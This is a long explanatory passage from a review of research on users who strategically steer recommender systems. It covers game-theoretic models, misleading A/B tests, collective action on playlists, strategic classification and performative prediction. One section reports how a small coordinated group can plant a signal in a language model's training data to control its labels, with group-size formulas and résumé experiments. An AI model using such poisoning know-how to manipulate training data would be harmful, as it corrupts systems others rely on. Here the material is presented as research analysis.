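The paper gives two other reasons to steer. A person's mood may change in ways the platform can't detect, and the algorithm may give too much weight to a single click.

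### Adding user models can backfire

In this game, adding more user models to correct a poor fit can lower the platform's payoff. Mia's case shows how, using the reasoning in the paper's proof and some invented numbers.

Suppose each of the three models predicts clicks on 95% of the films it covers. The platform now adds a fourth model, which predicts clicks on half of all films. Mia has clicked on half of the horror films and no comedies. "Only horror" is right about the comedies but greatly overestimates her clicks on horror, and the new model fits her record better overall. The platform therefore switches to it and fills half her feed with comedies.

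To get her horror feed back, Mia would have to click on about 78% of the horror films, including more than half of the ones she dislikes. That would cut her payoff from 0.50 per recommendation to about 0.22. Clicking honestly gives her 0.30, so she stops steering, and the platform's click rate falls from 50% to 30%.

The new model hurts the platform by taking away Mia's way of correcting it. Adding a model of someone who enjoys exactly Mia's six films would have helped, because she could have clicked honestly and received a feed of almost only those films.

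Cen and colleagues prove that such losses can occur for some users and some added models, but they don't establish how common the losses are. They also show that the losses disappear when users are naive, but this follows directly from their assumption that adding models never hurts the platform if the user's behaviour stays the same.

### Why the data mislead when the algorithm changes

Platforms often use old data to predict how a new algorithm would perform. If users are strategic, the prediction can be badly wrong even if the current algorithm is doing well.

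The paper's proof uses a viewer with broader tastes than Mia. This viewer, here called Leo, enjoys six of eight horror films and four of eight comedies. If he clicked on everything he enjoyed, he would get a mixed feed and click on 62.5% of it. Instead, he clicks only on the horror films he enjoys. With 5% of recommendations chosen at random, he clicks on about 73% of his feed, and the platform's model of him correctly predicts that rate.

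The platform then considers an algorithm that rarely shows films it has labelled toxic. These happen to be the six horror films Leo enjoys and the four comedies he dislikes. The platform's model treats all horror films alike, so it predicts that his click rate will fall by one or two percentage points. But Leo would switch to clicking only on comedies, and the platform would start sending him comedies, nearly all of which he would enjoy. His click rate would rise to more than 98%. Because of the model's prediction, the platform would probably reject the change, even though both it and Leo would have liked the result.

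The error comes partly from using a crude model, since "only horror" doesn't distinguish the films Leo enjoys from the others. Cen and colleagues therefore prove a more general result for a platform that can represent almost any behaviour, item by item. If the platform's payoff is about equally variable whatever the user does, its prediction can still be about as wrong as possible for some user and some new algorithm almost identical to the old one.

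The user in that proof is nearly indifferent between two very different ways of behaving, so a tiny change in the algorithm makes her switch. The cat-video example had a similar tipping point between two rounds and three. Cen and colleagues chose the user's payoffs to make the error as large as possible, so their theorem doesn't show how large errors usually are. For naive users, the platform can make the error as small as it likes by using finer models, if its algorithm responds smoothly to changes in belief.

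Steering can raise the platform's payoff and also corrupt its data. Leo's 73% click rate is real, and he achieves it by never clicking on comedies, which leads an algorithm that sorts people by genre to show him the genre he enjoys more. But his record then contains no clicks on the four comedies he enjoys, so an analyst cannot use it to learn what he would do under another algorithm. The platform's payoff is higher than it would be if Leo were naive under the same algorithm, and predictions from his record go wrong only when the algorithm changes and he changes his behavior in response.

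### How an A/B test can mislead

Companies often run A/B tests instead of predicting users' behavior from old data. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the current ranking or a new one and compares what they do under each, but the company still has to interpret the results.

Likes can rise because people are trying to correct a worse ranking, as Cen and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper. For example, a listener might hear 100 songs under each of two rankings. Under the old one, she enjoys 70 songs and presses like on 7 of them. Under the new one, she enjoys only 40 but presses like on 20 of them to get more songs she enjoys. A team that compared the rankings by likes would launch the new one, even though she enjoys fewer songs under it.

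The opposite mistake is also possible. If a new ranking is so good that people stop using likes to correct it, likes may fall and the company may abandon it.

Cen and colleagues present the misleading test as a possibility and don't document a case from a real platform. But their experiment suggests the effect could be large enough to matter, since participants who read that the algorithm tracked likes rated nearly twice as many songs as those who read that it tracked dwell time.

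Kohavi (2012) describes a test in which a bug in Microsoft's search engine Bing gave users very poor results, yet searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue also rose. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) explains that people had to search more often to find what they wanted. Searches per user failed as a measure of quality for a reason similar to what happens with steering, because people were putting in extra effort to make up for a bad result, although they weren't trying to train Bing. Bing's poor results were easy to recognize once someone looked at them, but a slightly worse music feed would be much harder to spot because the company doesn't know what each listener wants to hear.

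Tests of a new algorithm can also mislead because the algorithm is still adapting. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that the algorithm already in use shapes what people do, what is popular and what creators make, and that this behaviour becomes training data for later models. A new algorithm shown to a small group may do badly because it hasn't gathered enough data, or because creators haven't yet adapted to it. Steering could add to this problem, since people in a short test may still have habits from the old ranking.

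*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a field experiment in which a sleep-reminder campaign meant to reduce night-time use increased it. The campaign revealed a demand for the promoted content that ordinary use would not have shown, and the recommender learned from it. This did not require users to steer the system, so strategic behaviour is only one reason data from one algorithm may be a poor guide to another.

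### How far ahead a user has to plan

Mia judges a strategy only by the feed she ends up with, so the game leaves out what she loses while the platform is still learning. Shirali (2025) quantifies these losses in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. He uses Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a divided user, in which a forward-looking side decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive side determines for how long.

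In one example, a person opens a music service at work and wants calm music. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting but hard to turn off. The service is designed to keep her listening for as long as possible, so it favors the singer. She can refuse to listen, but then she gives up even the smaller pleasure of hearing the singer.

Suppose a calm piece is worth 1 to her and the singer 0.8. If she always accepts, she gets 0.8 every time. If she refuses once and the service then switches to calm music for good, she gets 0 now and 1 every time after. If she values each round at a fraction γ of the one before, refusing is better when γ is greater than 0.8.

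Shirali turns this into a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of rounds she takes into account. She will steer only if her horizon is longer than

value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

In this example the threshold is 1/0.2, or five rounds. It would be two rounds if the singer were worth 0.5, and 20 if the singer were worth 0.95. A user whose horizon is shorter than the threshold gives in and keeps listening to what suits the service.

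Shirali concludes that steering can be a substantial burden. The formula also shows that the horizon is longest when the two items are almost equally good, which is when each wrong recommendation harms the user least. Still, a user bears the burden of steering only once, while the small losses from never steering add up.

A single refusal is enough in this model because the algorithm is given each kind of user's behavior in advance. People who prefer the singer never refuse her, so one refusal shows that the user isn't one of them. Real services seem to need more refusals. In the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, the accounts that nearly cleared cooking videos from their feeds had each tapped "Not interested" about ten times. If the music service switched only after ten refusals, the listener's threshold would rise from five rounds to about 45.

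Shirali then adds a button that takes the user a little effort to press and only shows disinterest. Suppose pressing it lowers her payoff by 0.1, and the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does. She can now press the button and still play the singer up to half the times the system offers it. Her first round is worth about 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.3, instead of 0, and the threshold falls from 5 rounds to 3.5.

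She can't play the singer more than half the time, because the service would then get at least as much listening per recommendation from the singer as from calm music, and would have no reason to switch. The button helps her show who she is, but the service changes its recommendations only because she also listens less. The effort itself has no benefit in this model, and a button that took no effort would lower the threshold further, to three rounds.

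TikTok seems to do better on this point than the model's algorithm. The accounts in the audit watched each cooking video before tapping "Not interested", and the topic still almost disappeared. An algorithm that was optimized only for viewing time would probably have kept recommending cooking videos.

### Protecting an opinion by clicking less

Some people worry more about how the feed changes them than about how it represents them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a user whose opinion on some issue lies between −1 (against) and +1 (in favour). Her opinion moves towards the recommended item each time she clicks and drifts back towards her original view each time she doesn't. She wants to enjoy the content but end up close to her original view.

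The paper compares three rules for clicking. In its main simulation, the user starts at −1 and the platform always recommends content at +1. The simulation divides time into blocks of eight steps.

- **Always click.** Her opinion moves from −1 to about +0.38, so she ends up mildly in favour of something she used to oppose.
- **Click less and less.** Her opinion returns to −1, but she eventually stops using the service.
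- **Click less only when needed.** She cuts back whenever her opinion at the end of a block is at least 0.1 from where it started. With the paper's settings, she ends up clicking on two items in every eight.

If every click is worth the same and she cares equally about enjoyment and keeping her opinion, the long-run payoffs are about −0.19, 0 and 0.12, and cutting back when needed earns the highest. Someone who cared mostly about enjoyment would do better to click on everything.

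The third rule looks less successful in the middle of a block. After her two clicks, the user's opinion is at about +0.32, and it returns to almost −1 over the next six steps. She switches sides and back in every block, but the payoff counts only her opinion at the end. The result also depends on the assumption that people return to their original views when they stop clicking. If a change of mind lasted, breaks would protect her much less.

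In the mathematical part of the paper, the platform repeats the same recommendation forever, so the user can manage her own exposure but can't steer the feed. In some simulations, the platform tries something new every 18 steps and otherwise repeats whatever has earned it the most. The user's opinion jumps after some of the new recommendations, but the platform eventually settles on one item and the pattern returns.

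In the simulations, the platform does best when the user always clicks, so her caution costs it money, whereas Mia's steering increased the clicks her platform received. A platform that learned from the cautious user's record might also treat her caution as boredom and respond with more compelling material on the same subject. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh leave for future work the case of platforms that react to shifts in opinion.

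### How much users would have to know

Mia knows which models the platform uses, how it updates its belief, and what it will recommend as a result. Real users know far less. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that full knowledge is a strong assumption. They expect, but don't prove, that the effects they describe would only be worse without it.

If users act on mistaken beliefs about an algorithm, a platform that wants to predict how they will respond to a new one probably has to guess what they will believe about it as well as what they like. Two people with the same tastes may respond to the same change in opposite ways because they believe different things about it.

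The benefit to the platform depends on the user steering well. Suppose Mia wrongly believes that one click on a horror film will fill her feed with gore, so she clicks only on the comedy. The platform infers that she likes only comedy, and both sides lose because she clicks on 10 recommendations in 100, compared with 30 if she had been naive. The interviews and audits suggest that such mistakes are common enough to matter, since people ration likes that may have little immediate effect and many don't know about the buttons that work best.

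The 2024 version of the model replaces full knowledge with a belief that may be wrong, but the paper doesn't use it to prove anything about the platform's payoff.

Shirali assumes that users know how much they will enjoy each kind of item and that the algorithm knows how every kind of user behaves. A new user, or one with unusual habits, would have a harder time. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume less of their user, who has to notice how far her opinion has moved but doesn't have to understand the algorithm. People whose views change gradually may not be able to notice this.

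Cen and colleagues argue that platforms should design algorithms that give people a good feed when they click honestly, so that they don't need to steer. Until then, how much a person has to steer also depends on other users. In Shirali's model, if enough users share the listener's preference for calm music and are prepared to refuse the singer, the service plays calm music from the start and the listener never has to refuse anything. If most users prefer the singer, the listener has to refuse the singer's songs to show that her taste is different.

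## How steering by some users changes what others are shown

A recommender system trains one model on everyone's behaviour, so a person who steers her own feed also changes other people's. In the toy example with three listeners, Ana skipped a song she enjoyed in order to manage her own queue, and this cut her similarity to Ben from 1 to 1/3. If she then plays a new song that Ben and Chloe haven't heard, the service gives it a score of 1/3 for Ben instead of 1, so he is less likely to hear a song he would probably enjoy.

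On a service with millions of users, one skip makes almost no difference to anyone else. The effect becomes large when many people steer the same way, which can happen because they face the same incentives or have agreed to do it.

### When a whole group hides the same taste

Haupt and colleagues follow their TikTok survey with a model of people who face the same incentives. It is a game in three stages:

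1. The platform commits to a policy, which is a rule for turning a new user's record into a type of content.
2. In the "cold start", the platform shows her a mixture of items to learn her tastes, and she decides what to consume.
3. The platform applies the policy to her record, and she gets the chosen type of content from then on.

In this model, a user gains 1 from consuming an item she likes, loses 1 from consuming one she dislikes, and gets 0 from one she skips. The platform has the same goal as the user, so any harm comes from misread records rather than a conflict of interest.

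A naive platform treats every record as sincere and picks the policy that would be best if it were. An anticipating platform picks its policy knowing how users will respond to it. Users as a whole do at least as well with an anticipating platform, since it could always choose the naive platform's policy. But an anticipating platform has to know how common each set of tastes is, which is hard to learn from records that users have distorted.

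The paper's main example has a majority group, a minority group and three types of content. The table shows the share of each type that each group likes when the paper's free parameter is 0.1.

| | Majority items | Mainstream items | Minority items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority user | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Minority user | 0% | 90% | 90% |

The preprint's formula for the minority's size gives 57% of users, which isn't a minority, but the example also works at 45%. The cold start averages one item, with each item equally likely to be of any type. The value of the feed that follows is twice the share of its items that the user likes.

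The policy gives minority items to anyone who has consumed a minority item, and also to anyone who has consumed nothing. Everyone else gets majority items. A minority user then has these options:

| What she does in the cold start | Payoff in the cold start | Chance of a minority feed | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumes everything she likes | 0.60 | 81% | 2.05 |
| Avoids mainstream items | 0.30 | 100% | 2.10 |
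| Avoids mainstream items and consumes every minority item, liked or not | 0.27 | 100% | 2.07 |

An honest minority user gets the wrong feed if she consumes a mainstream item and no minority item, which has a probability of (1 − e^(−0.3)) × e^(−0.3), or about 19%. Avoiding mainstream items removes that risk. She loses 0.30 in the cold start by doing so, but the expected value of her feed afterwards rises by about 0.35.

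The preprint also concludes that minority users would consume minority items they dislike. But they have no reason to under the policy it models, because a user who avoids mainstream items is already certain to get the minority feed. Consuming disliked items would help slightly if the platform required at least one click on a minority item before showing that feed, and avoiding mainstream items would then be pointless. The survey respondent who finishes dull videos from the "correct" categories may believe that TikTok works this way.

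Once the whole minority avoids mainstream items, a naive platform infers that minority users dislike them. Any minority user who clicks on one then looks like a majority user. Haupt and colleagues prove a more general result for two groups of users: if one group distorts its behaviour, each member would do at least as well, and possibly better, if the other members were honest. The distortion makes the group's tastes look more extreme than they are, so the platform is more likely to misclassify members with moderate records.

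The distortion does considerable damage in the example, mostly to the majority. If everyone were honest, the platform would learn that both groups like mainstream items and would show those to anyone whose record was unclear. Minority users would get 2.40 instead of 2.10, and majority users 2.49 instead of 1.57. Majority users lose so much because more than half of them consume nothing in the short cold start, and the policy then shows them minority items, none of which they like.

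Honesty would also be stable, since a minority user gains nothing by avoiding mainstream items when the rest of her group is honest. But if the group already avoids them, no member can restore honesty in the group alone, and switching to honesty would lower her own payoff from 2.10 to 2.05.

These numbers come from an invented example in which users know the policy exactly. Nobody has measured whether minority groups on real platforms avoid popular content for this reason. Haupt and colleagues suggest ways the platform could address the problem, such as promising to ignore clicks on mainstream items.

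### Helping a minority by overrating what it likes

Some users steer in order to help other people, like the TikTok users who boosted creators they thought the app was suppressing. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 23% to 41%, and it includes anyone who has ever done this, even once. Even so, the share is higher than *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* would suggest. That paper holds that users rarely act strategically, and mentions fans who promote a favourite artist as one of the exceptions.

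Fedorova and colleagues study when such efforts work. Their platform has a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item. Because it cannot learn every rating, it approximates the table with a small number of taste patterns. Each pattern has a strength, called its singular value, and the platform keeps only the patterns stronger than some cutoff. A platform that can explore more has a lower cutoff.

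A table with seven users and three items shows what goes wrong.

| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fans of A (each) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three fans of B (each) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One fan of C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this example, each pattern's strength is the square root of its number of fans, which is about 1.73 each for A and B, and 1 for C. With a cutoff of 1.1, the platform drops the pattern for C. Its estimates for C's only fan are then all zero, so it recommends something popular, which she doesn't like, even though everyone rated honestly. Fedorova and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever the majority and the minority like entirely different items and the cutoff lies between the weakest majority pattern and the strongest minority one.

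Suppose that one fan of A and one fan of B each rate C at 0.9, although neither is interested in it. The strength of the weakest pattern rises from 1 to 1.23, so the platform keeps all three patterns and recommends C to the person who wants it. The two fans still get A and B, because they rated those higher, at 1.

The result depends on who the helpers are and on the size of the rating. If both helpers were fans of A, the weakest pattern would stay at exactly 1. The platform would treat liking C as part of liking A and recommend A to C's fan. In this example, a rating of 0.5 is just enough and 0.4 is too little. With a rating above 1, the helpers would start receiving C themselves.

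The general theorem guarantees success under three further conditions:

- The item has fans who like nothing else.
- The helpers rate it below what any majority user gives to their own favourite.
- There are enough helpers, rating it highly enough, to lift its pattern above the cutoff, and they don't all share the same favourites.

Every majority user and every fan of the chosen item is then shown a favourite item. But minority users who like other things still receive items they don't want.

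The platform also gains more accurate recommendations and, if it earns money from engagement, profits from the extra ratings. A campaign that its members see as a protest against the algorithm could therefore increase the company's revenue.

The result that nobody loses depends on measuring only the value of the final recommendation, which leaves out the time helpers spend on things they don't enjoy. Helpers would also need to know a good deal about the platform, including its cutoff, to choose the right rating. Fedorova and colleagues give a procedure for finding that rating and show that it still works when helpers' estimates of these quantities are slightly wrong, but the estimates of people with only a folk theory may be far off.

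They also tested the idea on data from the book site Goodreads, where the theorem's conditions didn't hold exactly. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 readers of young-adult fiction to pick two of four new books for each reader. In the altered versions, 80% of the readers of popular books added one of ten little-read books to their shelves, along with older books by some of the same authors.

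Test readers who had actually shelved one of the ten books stood to benefit. When the alternatives were by popular authors, the original model recommended the little-read book in 47 of 149 such cases, compared with 145 of 149 after the mildest version of the campaign. The share of all test readers who got at least one correct recommendation fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

This is a large improvement, but 80% is an enormous campaign. The researchers expect smaller campaigns would also work, but lacked the computing power to check. The comparison covers only readers who wanted the ten books, so it doesn't show how often the altered models would recommend those books to other readers.

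### How small a group can be

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group must be to change what a model learns by coordinating changes to its members' data. They call this algorithmic collective action. One person contributes too small a share of the data to have a lasting effect, but a group can succeed if its members all make the same unusual change to their data.

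In the basic version, members add a signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark in a video, and attach the label they want the model to learn, such as "high quality". The group succeeds with a person if the model gives that label once the signal is in her data. For an ideal learning algorithm, the share of people with whom it succeeds is at least

1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

where α is the group's share of the population and ξ is the share of ordinary records that already contain the signal. Δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly those ordinary records favour some other label. (Hardt and colleagues corrected the terms for less-than-ideal algorithms in 2024.)

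In the worst case, where Δ is 1, a group of 1% succeeds at least 90% of the time if one ordinary record in 1,000 contains the signal. If only one in 100,000 does, a group of 0.01% is enough to reach the same rate. The model learns what the signal means from the records that contain it, so a tiny group can succeed by supplying most of those records.

The researchers tested this on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, using a language model that tagged each résumé with skills. When members could change both the text and the tags, they achieved near-perfect success by altering fewer than 100 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed a few hundred. Better-trained models were easier to influence because they learned the planted pattern more reliably.

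*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) extends the theory to groups that have only a limited sample of data. People outside the group limit its influence more when there are more of them and when their data strongly associate the signal with a different label.

### Fans who reorder their playlists

The closest test on a real recommender comes from Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024). They took a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to continue people's playlists and trained it on a million playlists made by Spotify users between 2010 and 2017. In the simulation, fans of an artist each insert one new song into a playlist they own. The model learns which songs tend to follow which, so the fans' main decision is where to put the song.

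Small groups did best by inserting the new song right after the rarest song in each playlist. Few other playlists contain that song, so a single insertion can largely determine what the model learns to play after it. Larger groups did better by placing the new song just before a popular song that many members' playlists shared, which concentrated their effort on similar musical contexts.

The table gives the gain for small groups. Gain is the share of other playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of playlists that the fans changed. A gain of 1 would mean that the song appears in recommendations as often as in the data.

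| Playlists the fans changed | Gain at a random position | Gain after the rarest song | Other playlists that then get the song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

The last column is for placement after the rarest song. The results varied a lot between runs, especially for the smaller groups. The gain peaked at about 25, roughly 40 times that of an average song with the same number of appearances. At 2% of playlists, placing the song before popular songs gave a gain of about 10, so the model recommended it for roughly one playlist in five.

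Promoting the song without a plan achieved much less. For the smallest group, random placement had no effect, and neither did putting the song at the top of every playlist, which is probably what many fans would try first.

The gains in the table assume that fans know how often every song appears in the training data. With public Spotify streaming counts instead, a group with 1% of the playlists kept more than 85% of its gain, and a group with 0.1% kept about half. The simulation also left out the difficulty of organizing real fans and any attempt by a company to stop them.

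### Correcting a bias or taking someone's place

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner see this kind of action as a way to give little-known artists a fairer chance of being heard. In their data, 80% of recommendations went to 10% of artists, and popular songs got a larger share of recommendations than of playlist appearances. Extra recommendations for a new song counter this bias toward popular songs.

The harm to listeners also looked small. The researchers hid the end of each test playlist and checked whether the model could predict it. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, the promoted song displaced a correct prediction in less than 15% of cases. The displaced songs ranged from obscure to very popular, and no single artist lost much.

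A recommendation list has a fixed number of places. If fans get a song into a fifth of all lists, it displaces another song from each of those lists, and some of the displaced songs are as obscure as the one the fans are promoting. When these losses are spread across many songs, they are harder to notice, but the total is the same.

The method also works for people who can't claim to be correcting anything. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that stars could use it to extend their lead, and that one person who owns thousands of playlists could use it too. If the fans of many artists adopted it together, they would compete for the same places in the recommendations. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) adds the influence of other groups to the theory, but the playlist study tested only one group at a time.

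How much a campaign displaces other items from users' recommendations depends heavily on the recommender. In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) simulated coordinated accounts promoting 40 of 1,000 items and measured the share of other users' recommendations that went to those items. When the system recommended items at random, the campaign had practically no effect. When it ranked items by popularity, that share rose by 14 percentage points on film data and 47 on music data.

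A more elaborate recommender, which learned from the network of links between users and films, was much harder to influence. Added profiles had essentially no effect below a rate of about 20%, and at 25% they raised the promoted film's share by only 3.5 points. Profiles that interacted only with that film had almost no effect, however many were added. They also had to interact with popular films, which linked them to ordinary users.

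This gives real fans and activists, who already have ordinary histories, an advantage over crude fake accounts. It also means that the group size needed varies by system. A few hundred playlists could promote a new song on Deezer's model, while the film recommender resisted a campaign hundreds of times larger as a share of users.

Whether such a campaign corrects a bias depends mostly on whether the people it reaches want the item. In the Goodreads test, the readers did want the books, because the researchers looked at readers who had chosen them themselves. The playlist study couldn't test this because the promoted song was new to the data, so no listener had had the chance to choose or skip it.

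## Learning methods that expect signals to be manipulated

A platform that knows people steer its recommendations can account for this when it trains its models. Most methods predict how people would respond to each possible rule, then choose the rule that would work best after they respond. Others try to remove any gain from misreporting. Researchers developed these methods for decisions such as school admissions and loans, where nearly everyone wants the same outcome. Feed users mostly want different things, so only some of the advice works for feeds, and some of it backfires.

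### Predicting the response in advance

Strategic classification is the problem of sorting people correctly when they can change the data that determine how they are sorted. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which gives every possible record either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant then moves from her original record *x* to the record *x′* that maximizes

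*f(x′) − c(x, x′)*

where *c* is the cost of the change. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so she changes her record only if she can reach acceptance for less than that. Jury wants its decision to match what her original record deserved, and has to choose *f* before she moves.

The paper's example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do better. If the school uses this in admissions, parents can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with at least 100 books, each extra book costs a family 0.04, and a family will buy up to 49 books (for 1.96) but not 50. If the school requires 100 books, every family that started with 51 or more gets in. To admit only those that started with at least 100, it has to require 149.

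Raising the threshold makes the school's decisions accurate again, but families that started with 100 to 148 books now have to buy more to get the place they deserved. In a feed, a jazz fan might have to finish ten jazz songs to get the recommendations she would once have gotten after five.

The school also has to know what books cost. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient, nearly optimal method for costs like these, where each record has a price and the cost of changing one record into another is the difference between their prices. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a locally optimal classifier is also hard, under a standard assumption about computation.

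In a test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the strategic method beat a standard classifier even when its assumptions about what spammers lose by altering their reviews were substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming. Those losses are fairly easy to guess, since a spam message without its malicious link is useless to the spammer. It is harder to guess what a listener loses by skipping a song she likes.

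### When retraining settles on the wrong model

A platform can keep retraining on new data to try to catch up with users' responses, instead of modelling them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses when this works. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Strategic classification, in which people change their data because of the classifier, is a special case.

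Let *D(M)* be the data that people produce when model *M* is in use. The performative risk of *M* is its average error on *D(M)*. *M* is stable if no other model does better on *D(M)*, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. *M* is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of any model. Stable and optimal models can differ because the stability test compares every model on *D(M)*, even though a different model would have produced different data.

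The paper's biased-coin example adapts easily to a music service. Suppose a listener likes 70% of jazz songs and 30% of other songs when the service makes no distinction between them. If the service predicts a higher chance that she will like jazz, it places jazz more prominently, and she comes to like it more. For each percentage point by which the prediction for jazz exceeds 50%, her actual chance of liking a jazz song rises by a quarter of a point, and her chance of liking other songs falls by the same amount.

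| Model | Predicted chance she likes a jazz song | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any predictions | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable after retraining | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

Retraining moves the prediction from 70% to 75%, then to 76.25%, and gradually towards 76.7%, where it matches the data. It never reaches 90%, because data collected under that prediction would show that it was too high. The 90% prediction still has the lowest average error, because it makes the listener's behaviour more predictable.

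"Optimal" therefore means best at predicting, which may not be best for the listener. In this example, the service lowers its error by pushing her towards jazz, but she might prefer the stable model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. Under somewhat different conditions, every stable model is also close to an optimal one. Without these conditions, retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk, as an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows.

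There may also be no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that this can happen when a decision depends on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. For example, a service might count likes only while they predict well what people listen to. When it ignores likes, people press the button sincerely and likes become good predictors, so the service starts counting them. People then use likes to steer, the predictions get worse, and the service stops counting likes again.

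An optimal model always performs at least as well as a stable one. But *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) notes that an optimal model is harder to recognize, because data collected under one model generally don't show how another would perform.

### Trusting a signal less than the data suggest

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out what a designer should do when people differ in how much they game. Their model has a simple version that fits a music service. Each listener has a taste for jazz, *θ*, and a gaming ability, *γ*, which measures how strongly she pushes her signal when it counts. The service sees the signal *x* and multiplies it by a weight *β* to predict her taste:

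signal: *x = θ + βγ*

prediction: *βx = βθ + β²γ*

The more the service relies on the signal, the harder people push it. Suppose taste and gaming ability *γ* are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Setting the mean of *γ* to 0 loses no generality, because the service could subtract any push shared equally by all listeners and would be misled only by the differences between them.

The average squared error is then

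*(1 − β)² + β⁴*

The first term is the error from ignoring part of the listener's taste, and the second is the error from letting her gaming affect the prediction.

| What the service does | Weight *β* | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trusts it fully | 1 | 1.00 |
| Retrains until stable | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

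A weight of 1, which trusts the signal fully, would be right if nobody gamed the signal, but here it is no better than ignoring the signal. Each time the service retrains, the best weight for the data it has just collected is 1/(1 + *β*²), where *β* is the weight it used while collecting that data. Starting from 1, the weight goes to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and eventually settles at 0.68.

A service that knows how users respond to the weight can do slightly better by fixing it at 0.59. Lowering the weight a little from 0.68 barely increases the error for a given set of data, but it noticeably reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative.

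Keeping the weight at 0.59 is the hard part, because the service has to reject a change that looks like an improvement in every test on past data. New data collected at that weight would suggest raising it to 0.74. An engineer who tested 0.74 on the existing data would expect the error to fall from 0.29 to 0.26, but it would rise to 0.37 once listeners responded to the higher weight.

In this example, retraining achieves most of the possible gain, and commitment adds only 0.03. Frankel and Kartik show that commitment can add much more if gaming ability is strongly and negatively related to taste, so that the people with the weakest taste manipulate the signal the most. In an extreme case, retraining barely improves on ignoring the signal, while commitment gives nearly perfect predictions.

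Commitment also requires some market power. If many banks use the same credit score, one bank that underweights it loses accuracy without reducing gaming, because borrowers respond to all the banks together. A large video app has more to gain from committing, since many people adjust their behaviour to it specifically.

### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran what they believe is the first real-world test of a rule designed to withstand manipulation. Their latest account is *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), and an earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), gives more detail on some parts of the experiment.

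The researchers wanted to imitate apps that decide whether to lend money by analysing how applicants use their phones. Borrowers have a reason to work out what the lender's software rewards, and keeping its rules secret gives the lender only limited protection. The researchers cite a news report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

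One method assumes that people change a behaviour in proportion to the weight the model gives it, and by less when it is hard to change. It first estimates how hard each behaviour is to change, then chooses the weights that give the smallest error after people have responded. This shifts weight away from behaviours that are easy to fake, even if they predict well, and towards ones that are harder to fake. Standard ways of simplifying a model don't do this, because they keep the behaviours that predicted best before anyone had a reason to fake them.

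The researchers illustrate the difference with a simulation designed to make manipulation matter a lot. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining first cut the error to 1,491, then raised it to 4,215, and was still switching between good and bad rules after 1,000 rounds. The robust rule had a higher training error, 7.27, but its error in use was only 6.86.

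In the field experiment, 1,557 adults in the Nairobi area installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones. Participants received a new challenge each week. For the first few weeks, they earned the same amount whatever they did, as a baseline. Later, randomly chosen participants earned money for changing one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings.

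These payments showed which behaviours were easy to change. According to the 2020 version, each additional US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while each additional cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people they called by only 0.5. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and the average length of calls was easier to manipulate than its variability. People at the 90th percentile found gaming 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th, and differences of this kind cause the problem in Frankel and Kartik's model.

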